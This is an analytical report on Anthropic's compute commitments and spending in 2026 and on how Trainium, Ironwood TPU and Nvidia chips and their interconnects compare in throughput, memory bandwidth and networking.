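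The largest shift is in what Anthropic currently pays for. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic didn't name the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, point out that SpaceX earned $5.028 billion that quarter from "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. If the two sums are the same money, about half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending went to Nvidia GPUs at SpaceX.

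Anthropic says that short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable long-term compute, so half the spending buys less than half the computing power. If it cost twice as much, the short-term chips would provide about a third of the capacity. SpaceX's share was still growing. Once SpaceX delivers everything, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the fee will reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill in the third quarter. Anthropic therefore probably entered December spending more on Nvidia GPUs than on TPUs and Trainium together, even though most of its contracted gigawatts are for TPUs and Trainium.

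### How much was running by late 2026

The available estimates cover all of Anthropic's capacity, not just its TPUs. Peterson (2026), an analyst at 22V Research, used the company's deals to estimate 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives 1.4 gigawatts for 2025, 5 for 2026, 9.5 for 2027 and over 15 for 2028. Parekh's figures may be the amounts due under contract by each year, in which case late deliveries would make actual capacity in 2026 lower than 5 gigawatts.

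Adding up the known sites suggests a lower figure. The three Rainier campuses account for up to 1.55 gigawatts of IT power. The 2025 TPU deal would add a little over one gigawatt if Google and Broadcom have delivered all of it. Colossus 2 has about 1.25 gigawatts, but SpaceX also trains its own Grok models there. Counting all of this capacity gives about 4 gigawatts. The sum leaves out some capacity, including the older Colossus site and ordinary Amazon and Microsoft data centres, so 5 gigawatts is possible but not established.

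Anthropic's spending provides a rough check on how many of the TPUs had been delivered. Excluding short-term compute, its third-quarter bill was about $4.9 billion. If the $42 billion rental from Google runs for five years, the full 600,000 chips would cost $2.1 billion a quarter, leaving $2.8 billion for Rainier and everything else. These figures fit a complete or partial delivery equally well. Anthropic's minimum spending period with Google began in April 2026, so some of the TPUs were almost certainly running by then. It is unknown whether they had passed a gigawatt by the end of the year.

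### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $517 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because they count different things. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, published before the S-1, gives the lowest total. The outlet compiled deals since October 2025 and said there might be others it didn't know about. A $200 billion agreement with Google was in the news at the time. The S-1 gives a much lower minimum for Google Cloud, but Zinner warns that the two figures may cover different agreements.

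Forlini's total of $542–567 billion combines $417 billion for agreements that start in 2026 and 2027 with $125–150 billion for the TPUs due between 2028 and 2031. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic signing the Google and Amazon contracts in March and April 2026.

Reports based on a draft of the S-1 put the total at up to $750 billion. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, that included up to $150 billion still under negotiation. The published S-1 left the total blank, so readers had to add up the amounts themselves. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both arrived at about $800 billion.

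Anthropic supplied the missing figure, $895.4 billion, on 2 November. It covers purchase commitments and leases, both those signed by 30 September and those signed later, and nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. On 10 November Anthropic raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The last figure, $900.9 billion, is the most complete, but it is a poor guide to capacity in the next few years. Only $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The other half is due from 2031 to 2045. Some of it is rent for buildings and power, on leases that can last four times as long as those for chips. Dividing the total by the price of a chip would therefore greatly overstate the number of chips Anthropic will have.

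### How firm the capacity is

"Up to" sets only a maximum, so Anthropic could take 600,000 TPUs, or AMD could deliver one gigawatt, and still meet the stated terms. The Amazon contract is for up to 5 gigawatts and at least $110 billion. At the price Patel and colleagues estimated for rented TPUs, $110 billion would pay for between 1.5 and 2 gigawatts. Trainium may be cheaper, but the minimum probably still covers much less than 5 gigawatts.

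The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. If Anthropic spent only $100 billion of its $121.3 billion minimum with Google, it would owe the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. Anthropic can leave each contract only if its supplier seriously breaches it, although it can cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The three minimums come to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion total.

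Take-or-pay terms commit the buyer to pay but don't guarantee that the capacity will be delivered, because the supplier still has to obtain power, buildings and chips. The promised payments help by letting the supplier borrow. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes how this works across Anthropic's leases. The company spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and other companies were using those leases to finance construction.

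About $213.8 billion of the commitments either depend on conditions not yet met or let one party terminate now. For example, Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. AMD's agreement depends on pricing and financing terms. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this amount by September 2027, so if these agreements fell through, they would mostly reduce capacity in later years.

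SpaceX's contracts pose a more immediate risk. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quotes the same 90-day clause from SpaceX's prospectus for the first agreements. SpaceX could therefore take back a large share of Anthropic's running GPUs by the middle of 2027, for example to train its own models. Anthropic may also want to leave, since it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrives. The $213.8 billion doesn't seem to include SpaceX, because six months of SpaceX's full fee in mid-2027 would come to more than $18 billion, while Anthropic expects to pay $4.3 billion on conditional contracts in all of 2027.

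### Suppliers that are also investors

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also invest in it. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under a March 2026 agreement and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion in April and may add up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. AMD is committing up to $5 billion, and Broadcom has its $42 billion of notes.

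Critics see such deals as circular. A supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's chips, and the supplier reports higher sales than it otherwise would. If the customer runs into trouble, the supplier can lose both sales and the value of its shares in the customer. Amazon is an extreme case because it values its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend with it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its own customers can leave at any time.

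A more favourable reading is that the investments help both sides plan. A supplier with a stake in Anthropic has a reason to deliver on time, and Amazon's milestones link its money to capacity. Even if Google and Amazon provide everything they have offered since March, the money would cover only about 25% of Google's contract minimum and 18% of Amazon's. Anthropic has to find the rest, and so far it can. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, well above its compute bill, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its purchases around a weak-demand scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

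For Google and Amazon, the second reading seems stronger, because most of what they receive will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. The circular reading fits Broadcom better. Its notes replace the rent, so up to $42 billion of equipment could be running before Broadcom receives any cash for it. Anthropic is more likely to get the TPUs this way because it doesn't need the money up front, but if revenue falls short, it will be left with a growing debt at 9% interest.

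An investment also doesn't stop a supplier from putting itself first. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build AI products that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warns in the S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are scarce.

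## Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips compared on their specifications

Amazon, Google and Anthropic mostly describe capacity in chips or gigawatts, but one chip can have several times the computing power of another. The table lists six chips in order of release. The throughput and memory figures come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* and its Trainium2 counterpart, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and Nvidia's specifications.

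| Chip | Available | BF16 (teraFLOP/s) | FP8 (teraFLOP/s) | HBM (GB) | HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 W |
| Trainium2 | Dec 2024 | 667 | 1,299 | 96 | 2.9 | about 500 W |
| GB200 | early 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 186 | 8.0 | about 1,200 W |
| GB300 | mid-2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 278 | 8.0 | 1,400 W |
| Ironwood | Nov 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 | 7.4 | about 1,000 W |
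| Trainium3 | Dec 2025 | 671 | 2,517 | 144 | 4.9 | unclear |

Nvidia's newer figures need converting to speeds per GPU without sparsity. Nvidia rates the GB200 by the rack of 72 GPUs, at 720 petaFLOP/s in FP8 with sparsity. Halving that to remove the effect of sparsity and dividing by 72 gives 5 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which matches SemiAnalysis's figure. Nvidia also gives 20 petaFLOP/s for a GB200 "superchip", which contains two GPUs, so that figure is four times the speed of one GPU without sparsity.

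The memory figures have smaller discrepancies. AWS and Google state capacity in GiB, which is 7% larger than a GB, so Trainium2's 96 GiB is about 103 GB. AWS lists Trainium3's memory bandwidth as 4.7 terabytes per second in a guide for programmers, 4% less than on its specification page.

The power figures are the least reliable in the table. The Trainium2 figure is an estimate from SemiAnalysis, and the GB300 figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Google has said only that 9,216 Ironwood chips need nearly 10 megawatts, and XPU.pub inferred from this that each chip needs about 1,000 watts. For Trainium3, Epoch AI's estimates for the newest New Carlisle buildings imply about 1,220 watts per chip, including the chip's share of server and network power. The comparable figure for Trainium2 is 870 watts.

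Nvidia's dates are approximate. Google said in November 2025 that Ironwood would be generally available within weeks, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025). AWS declared Trainium3 generally available on 2 December 2025 in *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), but Amazon later said that the chip first shipped at the beginning of 2026.

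### How the chips are designed

Ironwood gets its throughput from a few very large systolic arrays. Each 256-by-256 array does 131,072 FLOP per clock cycle, so either eight arrays at 2.2 GHz or sixteen at 1.1 GHz would reach the rated 2,307 teraFLOP/s. XPU.pub inferred a clock speed of 1.1 GHz. Each of the H100's tensor cores (Nvidia's matrix units) does only about 1,024 FLOP per cycle.

In a large grid, every input passes through up to 256 columns, so the chip fetches it once and uses it many times. That reduces the memory traffic and control circuitry needed for each FLOP. But some cells go unused when a matrix doesn't fit the grid. A matrix 300 columns wide takes two passes, with 41% of the cells idle on average.

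Google builds each Ironwood from two chiplets, small chips in one package, to make manufacturing cheaper. Each chiplet has its own matrix units and half the HBM, and a fast link joins the two. Unlike the two cores of the TPU v5p, the chiplets don't share memory, so software treats one Ironwood as two devices. Each chiplet also has a small, fast on-chip memory, and programmers have to tune how much of it a program uses.

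Ironwood's peak BF16 performance is 2,307 teraFLOP/s, five times the TPU v5p's 459. Google advertised a tenfold gain, which is based on Ironwood's FP8 rating. The v5p is no faster in FP8 than in BF16.

A Trainium chip has eight NeuronCores, each with four engines that run in parallel. The tensor engine is a systolic array that multiplies matrices. The vector and scalar engines do the simpler arithmetic between multiplications, and a programmable engine handles unusual operations. AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture Guide for NKI* also lists 128 DMA (direct memory access) engines, which only move data.

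Trainium chips multiply large matrices in blocks. A DMA engine copies a block of each matrix from HBM into an on-chip memory called SBUF. The tensor engine multiplies the blocks and adds up the results in a second on-chip memory, PSUM. Meanwhile, the DMA engines fetch the next blocks, so the tensor engine is rarely idle if the software schedules this well. Trainium2 has 224 MiB of SBUF, or 28 MiB per core, and Trainium3 has 256 MiB.

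With Trainium3, AWS nearly doubled FP8 throughput but left BF16 throughput almost unchanged, so a laboratory that trains in BF16 gets more memory but a chip that is hardly any faster at arithmetic. The higher FP8 rating is for MXFP8, an FP8 format in which a small block of numbers shares one scaling factor. Trainium3 runs no faster in 4-bit formats than in 8-bit ones, whereas GB200 runs twice as fast in 4-bit formats, at 10,000 teraFLOP/s. Storing weights in 4 bits still helps on Trainium3 because the chip has fewer bytes to read, which AWS says doubles the rate at which it loads weights.

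Nvidia's design started from graphics, and the company added matrix hardware in stages: tensor cores in 2017, a unit for copying blocks of data between memories in the H100's generation, and a separate memory for running totals in the GB200's. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), which traces this history, considers Trainium the cleaner design because AWS planned it around blocks of matrices from the start. AWS engineers taught Chen, Shan and Gao the architecture and helped validate their tests, so their view may lean towards Amazon's. Nvidia's later additions do much the same jobs as Trainium's DMA engines and PSUM, so the two designs are now more alike than their histories suggest.

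The GB300 is mostly a GB200 with 50% more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic. According to Nvidia, a GB300 rack's FP64 throughput, which scientific simulations need, is 100 teraFLOP/s, compared with 2,880 for a GB200 rack. For training in BF16 or FP8, the extra memory is the main benefit.

### Memory bandwidth compared with arithmetic

GB200 has 3.75 times Trainium2's BF16 throughput but only 2.76 times its memory bandwidth, so Trainium2 has about 36% more bandwidth per unit of arithmetic throughput. The table gives the point at which each chip's work changes from memory-limited to arithmetic-limited. A lower number means the chip has more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic throughput.

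| Chip | FLOP per byte, BF16 | FLOP per byte, FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 137 | 514 |
| Trainium2 | 230 | 448 |
| H100 | 295 | 591 |
| GB200, GB300 | 313 | 625 |
| Ironwood | 313 | 625 |

Trainium2 reads the weights of the one-billion-weight model from the introduction in 690 microseconds, and GB200 reads them in 250. If each chip is decoding for 100 customers at once, the arithmetic takes 300 microseconds on Trainium2 and 80 on GB200. Reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic on both chips, so GB200 is 2.76 times as fast. In pretraining, with 1,000 tokens at once, the arithmetic takes 3,000 microseconds on Trainium2 and 800 on GB200. The arithmetic now takes longer than reading the weights, so GB200 is 3.75 times as fast.

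Replacing 1,000 GB200s would take about 3,750 Trainium2 chips in pretraining, but only about 2,760 in decoding. Reinforcement learning falls in between. If generating attempts takes 80% of each step on GB200s and updating the model takes the rest, the step would take about three times as long on the same number of Trainium2 chips (0.8 × 2.76 + 0.2 × 3.75 ≈ 3.0). Serving also includes prefill, which is arithmetic-heavy, so Trainium2 compares less well with the GB200 when prompts are long and answers are short.

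Trainium2 compares better with GB200 in decoding than in pretraining, but GB200 still does slightly more decoding per watt. At the table's power figures, the 2,760 Trainium2 chips needed to match 1,000 GB200s in decoding would draw 1.4 megawatts, against 1.2 for the GB200s. The gap is much wider in pretraining, at 1.9 megawatts against 1.2. Trainium2 can still be the better purchase if it is cheap enough, and it needs a smaller discount for decoding than for pretraining.

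Bandwidth matters more for mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes in detail Amazon's Ergo model, which has 256 experts and sends each token to eight, so each expert receives on average one token in 32. In BF16, a group of Trainium2 chips would have to decode about 7,400 tokens together before arithmetic limited the experts' work, and a group of GB200s would need 10,000. Few operators can gather batches that large, so memory bandwidth remains the limit for most decoding.

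Trainium2 also has about twice as much memory capacity per unit of BF16 throughput as GB200, which leaves more room for conversation caches.

Trainium3's advantage over GB200 in memory bandwidth per FLOP depends heavily on the number format. Trainium3 has 2.3 times as much in BF16 but only 22% more in FP8. AWS advertises Trainium3 as having an "improved memory-to-compute balance", which is true relative to Trainium2 in BF16. In FP8, however, Trainium3 has about 13% less bandwidth per FLOP than Trainium2, because arithmetic throughput grew faster than bandwidth.

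Ironwood and GB200 have the same ratio of compute to memory bandwidth in both formats, so the argument for using Trainium for decoding does not apply to TPUs. On these specifications, Ironwood is similar to GB200 but slightly slower.

Anthropic's use of Trainium is consistent with the chips' ratios of bandwidth to FLOPs. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs customer inference and the text-generation phase of reinforcement learning on Trainium2 and Trainium3. But it attributes Trainium's strength in inference to software. Models change slowly once they are serving customers, whereas researchers constantly try new designs and need a wide range of functions, which Trainium's software long lacked. A 36% difference in bandwidth per FLOP is modest, and software may well have mattered more.

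### One million chips of each kind

Both the Amazon and the Google arrangements have produced headlines about a million chips. A million Ironwoods have a peak FP8 throughput of 4,614 exaFLOP/s, equal to about 2.3 million H100s, while a million Trainium2 chips equal about 660,000 H100s. A million Ironwoods match about 3.5 million Trainium2 chips in peak FP8 throughput, 2.5 million in memory bandwidth and 2 million in memory capacity.

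The 400,000 Ironwoods that Anthropic is buying would have about as much FP8 throughput as 1.42 million Trainium2 chips, which is almost exactly the number Amazon had "landed" across the whole company by February 2026. Project Rainier's half a million chips have the throughput of about 140,000 Ironwoods. If some of the 600,000 rented TPUs are from older generations, the Google deal provides less computing power than these ratios suggest. A TPU v6e, for example, is rated at 918 teraFLOP/s in FP8, a fifth of Ironwood's figure.

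The chips differ much less in power use than in FP8 throughput. A million Trainium2 chips need about 870 megawatts of IT power, and a million Ironwoods would need roughly 1,100 if Google's figure of 10 megawatts for 9,216 chips covers the same equipment. In that case, a gigawatt of Ironwoods would deliver nearly three times the FP8 throughput of a gigawatt of Trainium2, and so add much more to Anthropic's training capacity.

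Amazon's more recent chip counts are also hard to interpret because they combine generations. One Trainium3 counts as 1.27 H100s, about twice as much as one Trainium2. But this conversion is based on FP8 throughput, and the two Trainium chips have practically the same throughput in BF16.

### The next generation

Several of Anthropic's largest contracts deliver capacity in 2027 or later, and much of that capacity will probably come from chips newer than those in the first table.

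AWS began renting out Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the GB300, on 1 December 2026, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. AWS's chief executive said that its Vera Rubin systems were 2.5 times as fast as its GB300 systems at inference and nearly twice as fast at training. Nvidia said each Rubin GPU would have 288 GB of memory and about 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That is 2.75 times the GB300's bandwidth, so the inference gain is about what we would expect for a workload limited by memory bandwidth.

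Trainium3SR, which AWS introduced the same day, is so far available only as a limited preview. Its memory is SRAM located on the processor itself. A Trainium3 reads the prompt and passes the conversation to the Trainium3SR, which writes the answer. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) gives Ergo's speed as 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips.

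SRAM is fast but takes up a lot of room. Trainium3 has 576 times as much HBM as SBUF, its on-chip SRAM. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so holding the model entirely in SRAM would probably take a large number of chips. Trainium3SR therefore seems best suited to customers who will pay extra for quick answers, and it would add little to pretraining.

Google has announced an eighth generation of TPUs, with separate chips for training and inference. In late November 2026, Google Cloud's documentation still listed Ironwood as its latest available TPU. Anthropic could have received newer chips before ordinary customers, but its contract with Google and Broadcom for next-generation TPUs doesn't start until 2027.

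AWS has announced Trainium4 and expects the first systems to be in production in the second half of 2027. It promises ten times Trainium3's 4-bit throughput, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity, or about 25,000 teraFLOP/s, 24.5 terabytes per second and 288 GB. A year earlier, AWS was targeting at least six times the 4-bit throughput, three times the FP8 throughput and four times the bandwidth, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*.

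The tenfold figure overstates the likely gain for training, because Trainium3 gets no speed-up from 4-bit numbers and Trainium4 apparently does. If Trainium4 runs FP8 at half its 4-bit speed, it would reach about 12,600 teraFLOP/s in FP8, five times Trainium3's rating. Bandwidth would also grow fivefold, so the ratio of compute to bandwidth would stay at 514 FLOP per byte.

AWS is also trying to reduce the number of bytes Trainium4 has to read. Trained weights cluster around a central value, so a 4-bit format with 16 evenly spaced levels uses many of them for values that rarely occur. The chip will instead encode up to 256 numbers together. In AWS's tests, this raised the effective precision of 4-bit weights from 78% to 98%, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). It also shrank the cache of a conversation by a factor of 3.54 with almost no loss of quality. If that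 holds for Claude, reading the cache would take less than a third of the time, in addition to the gain from faster memory.

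## How the chips are connected

Nvidia's switches connect 72 GPUs in one scale-up domain, while Google's torus connects as many as 9,216 TPUs. Amazon used a small torus for Trainium2 and is moving to switches with Trainium3. The better design depends on what data the chips have to exchange.

### What the chips exchange

Engineers split a training run across chips in several ways at once. In data parallelism, chips run copies of the model and sum their gradients at every step, using an operation called an all-reduce that gives every chip the total. As How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* points out, this can happen in the background. Once a chip has one layer's gradients, the network can start summing them while the chip computes the next layer's. A slow network doesn't delay training as long as the sums finish before the computation does.

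Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across several chips, so each chip gets only part of every result. The chips must combine these parts in every layer before continuing, so any network delay stops the computation. The book puts the useful limit on TPU v5p at 8 to 16 chips for most models, because beyond that the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. This needs little bandwidth, but the later chips are idle until the first results arrive. Engineers reduce the idle time by sending many small batches through the pipeline, which makes the software harder to write and debug.

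Mixture-of-experts models add a fourth kind of traffic. The experts are on different chips, so each token's data must go to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must come back. Any chip may need to send data to any other, which makes this an all-to-all exchange. DeepSeek R1 needs about 120 of these exchanges per token, two in nearly every layer, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*.

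Tensor parallelism and expert routing therefore belong inside the scale-up domain, while gradient sums and pipelines can use the slower scale-out network. Chip throughput has been growing faster than the bandwidth of either network. Between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, BF16 throughput grew by a factor of 7.2, while NVLink bandwidth tripled and scale-out bandwidth doubled, according to Hazy Research's *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (2025).

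### The scale-up domains

A Trainium2 UltraServer connects 64 chips across two racks in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus. Each chip has four links of 128 gigabytes per second and two of 64, for a total of 640 in each direction. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) explain in *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* that the two slower links are a compromise. The chip has enough connections for a 32-chip torus with equally fast links, but a 64-chip torus is more useful for large models even though one of its three dimensions is slower. All the links are copper, which is cheap and rarely fails. If a chip fails, however, the other 63 can't do useful work.

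Google also starts with a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, which fills one rack, but it can connect 144 of these cubes through optical circuit switches. An optical circuit switch reflects the light from one fibre into another and keeps that connection until Google's software changes it. An ordinary switch instead converts the light to electrical signals, reads the address on each packet and forwards it.

In a cube that works alone, the switch connects the fourth chip in a row back to the first, closing the ring. To make the row eight chips long, the switch connects the fourth chip to the first chip of another cube, which can be anywhere in the data centre. A full pod needs 48 of these switches, one for each of the 16 positions on a cube's face in each of three directions. If a chip fails, Google loses the whole cube of 64 chips but can replace it with another.

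Customers rarely use the maximum of 9,216 chips. According to Patel and colleagues, in November 2025 Google supported slices (parts of a pod that work as one torus) of 4 to 2,048 chips. Larger slices are more likely to contain a fault, so they are available less of the time.

Nvidia's GB200 rack connects each of its 72 GPUs to NVLink switches at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Nvidia advertises this as 1.8 terabytes per second, which counts both directions.

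Trainium3's switched domains come in an air-cooled version with 64 chips and a liquid-cooled version with 144. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, expected the smaller version to make up most of 2026 production. New Carlisle uses air cooling, so any Trainium3 chips there are probably in 64-chip domains. Both versions span two racks. Only 16 of each chip's 144 active lanes go to the other rack, so a chip can send only 128 of its 1,152 gigabytes per second there.

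| Domain | Chips | Connection | GB/s per chip, each way | Total HBM (TB) | Total HBM bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 64 | torus | 640 | 6.1 | 186 |
| Trainium3, air-cooled | 64 | switches | 1,152 | 9.2 | 314 |
| Trainium3, liquid-cooled | 144 | switches | 1,152 | 20.7 | 706 |
| Ironwood, full pod | 9,216 | torus | 600 | 1,770 | 68,200 |
| GB200 | 72 | switches | 900 | 13.4 | 576 |

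The Ironwood bandwidth follows from its six links of 800 gigabits per second, or 100 gigabytes per second each.

Trainium chips also have separate cores for communication, so sending data takes no time away from the arithmetic. On Nvidia's GPUs, communication programs usually run on the same processors as the model, and engineers have to tune how many each gets.

### Why a torus is good at sums

In a ring of four chips, no chip is more than two links from any other. The longest path in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus is therefore 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 links, or hops. On a GB200 rack, every message passes through one switch. Trainium3 falls in between for now, because its first switches have too few ports to connect every chip directly. Some messages need three hops in the 64-chip version and four in the 144-chip version.

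Long paths hardly matter for an all-reduce, because the chips can do it by talking only to their neighbours. Suppose 64 chips in a ring each hold a 10-gigabyte array of gradients, which is what 5 billion weights produce in BF16. Each chip divides its array into 64 pieces. It sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After 63 steps, each chip holds the complete sum of one piece. The chips then pass the finished pieces around the ring in another 63 steps. A torus can run several rings at once to use all its links, so the time is at least:

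**time = 2 × array size × (chips − 1) ÷ chips ÷ bandwidth per chip**

For 64 Ironwoods, that is 2 × 10 × 63 ÷ 64 ÷ 600, or 33 milliseconds. A full pod of 9,216 also takes 33 milliseconds, because each chip sends almost the same amount of data however many chips there are. Real systems can come close to these speeds. A test in *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, part of How To Scale Your Model, reached about 95% of the links' rated bandwidth for large transfers on an older TPU.

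### Why it is worse at all-to-all traffic

In an all-to-all exchange, most data passes through other chips and uses bandwidth on every link it crosses. The average distance in a ring is a quarter of its length, so a message in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus travels an average of one hop along each of the three axes. Each Ironwood has 200 gigabytes per second of bandwidth along each axis, so it can send at most 200 gigabytes per second to chips spread evenly across the cube. In a full pod arranged as 16 × 24 × 24, messages travel an average of six hops along each of the longer axes, and the limit falls to 200 ÷ 6, or about 33 gigabytes per second.

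On Trainium2, the two slower links set the limit at 128. On Trainium3, half the traffic must cross to the other rack, so the limit is about 256, although traffic within a rack can go much faster. The table gives the best case for each system, with every link fully used.

| Domain | 10 GB all-reduce | All-to-all, GB/s per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, 64 chips | 31 ms | 128 |
| Trainium3, 64 or 144 chips | 17 ms | about 256 |
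| Ironwood, 64 chips | 33 ms | 200 |
| Ironwood, 9,216 chips | 33 ms | 33 |
| GB200, 72 chips | 22 ms | 900 |

GB200 is only about 40% faster than Trainium2 at all-reduce but seven times as fast at all-to-all traffic, which matters more for a mixture-of-experts model.

When a model generates its answer token by token, the messages between chips are often so small that the number of hops matters more than bandwidth. Each hop takes about a microsecond on a TPU. Gupta and Mugazambi, two Google employees, calculate in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) that the longest path in a 1,024-chip torus is 16 hops. With 120 exchanges per token, as in DeepSeek R1, those hops could add up to 1.9 milliseconds per token.

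Google and Amazon have responded to this weakness. Google's TPU 8i, the eighth-generation chip for serving, replaces the torus with Boardfly, a layout with more long-distance links and at most seven hops between any two chips. Google says Boardfly reduces latency by up to 50% in communication-heavy work. TPU 8t, the training chip, keeps the torus and extends it to 9,600 chips. Amazon added switches to Trainium3 because they suit mixture-of-experts models better, according to Patel and colleagues.

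Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that Amazon's communication library for Trainium didn't support all-to-all traffic, citing a request on the library's public issue page that had been open since 2022. AWS then closed the request, saying the feature had existed for a year.

### Do the largest models need TPU pods?

A model runs most efficiently when it fits inside one domain. At 8 bits per weight, a model with 30 trillion weights takes up 30 terabytes. That is too much for a GB200 rack, a 144-chip Trainium3 domain, or a rack of 72 GB300 or Vera Rubin GPUs, which holds about 20 terabytes. A slice of 256 Ironwoods has 49 terabytes of memory, enough for the model and many conversation caches. By this reasoning, TPUs are the best chips for models with tens of trillions of weights until Nvidia ships larger domains. Nvidia plans racks with about 147 terabytes for its Rubin Ultra chips,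 but they probably won't be common before 2028.

The advantage is mainly speed. Suppose an operator puts half of the 30-trillion-weight model on each of two GB300 racks. With a large batch, each rack reads all 15 terabytes of its weights for each token, which takes 26 milliseconds at 576 terabytes per second. Every token passes through the first rack and then the second, so it takes 52 milliseconds. If all 144 GPUs were in one domain, they could read both halves at once and finish in 26 milliseconds. The two racks still produce as many tokens in total as one 144-GPU domain would, because the first can start on another batch while the second is working. But each customer's response takes twice as long, and so does each attempt in reinforcement learning.

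This probably doesn't matter much. A model can span several domains, and pipelines need little bandwidth between them. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 15 terabytes and fits in one GB300 rack. Models with one or two trillion weights fit in any of these domains at 8 bits. Patel and colleagues expected even the 64-chip Trainium3 domain to be enough for models with two to three trillion weights. They expected a clear benefit from 144 chips only above four trillion. The larger torus is also slower at routing tokens to experts. In a 256-chip slice arranged as 4 × 8 × 8, each Ironwood can send about 100 gigabytes per second in an all-to-all exchange, a ninth of what a GB200 can send.

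TPU pods therefore probably serve models of this size faster, but by less than their memory capacity suggests. The benefit to Anthropic also depends on whether models with tens of trillions of weights are good enough to justify their cost.

### The scale-out networks

Amazon's scale-out network is EFA (Elastic Fabric Adapter), which runs on Ethernet hardware but uses Amazon's own protocol to spread packets over many paths and steer them around congestion. A Trainium2 chip in an UltraServer gets 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second of EFA bandwidth, about 1/25 of its NeuronLink bandwidth. Most Trainium3 chips get the same, although AWS also has a version with twice as much.

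Nvidia sells two alternatives: InfiniBand, a separate type of network that comes from supercomputing, and Spectrum-X, its version of Ethernet for AI. Each GPU in a GB200 rack has a 400-gigabit connection, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*.

Google's data centre network can join 16 Ironwood pods, or 147,456 chips, although Patel and colleagues thought existing clusters might have only four or eight pods. Google's new Virgo network connects 134,000 TPU 8t chips with a total bandwidth of 47 petabits per second, or about 350 gigabits per second per chip. Google says this is up to four times the previous generation's bandwidth, so an Ironwood chip probably has about 90 gigabits, or 11 gigabytes, per second.

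EFA's main critics are the analysts at SemiAnalysis. In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that it was slower and harder to use than InfiniBand, Spectrum-X and other Ethernet networks, and that the newest version was improving but still behind. AWS says that EFA encrypts all traffic and makes very large networks possible without expensive switches that store packets during congestion. Patel and colleagues were not convinced that EFA improves performance on Nvidia GPUs, but they found the experience on Trainium "far better" because AWS controls all the hardware and software there. The criticism therefore applies much less to Anthropic's Trainium clusters than to Nvidia GPUs rented from Amazon.

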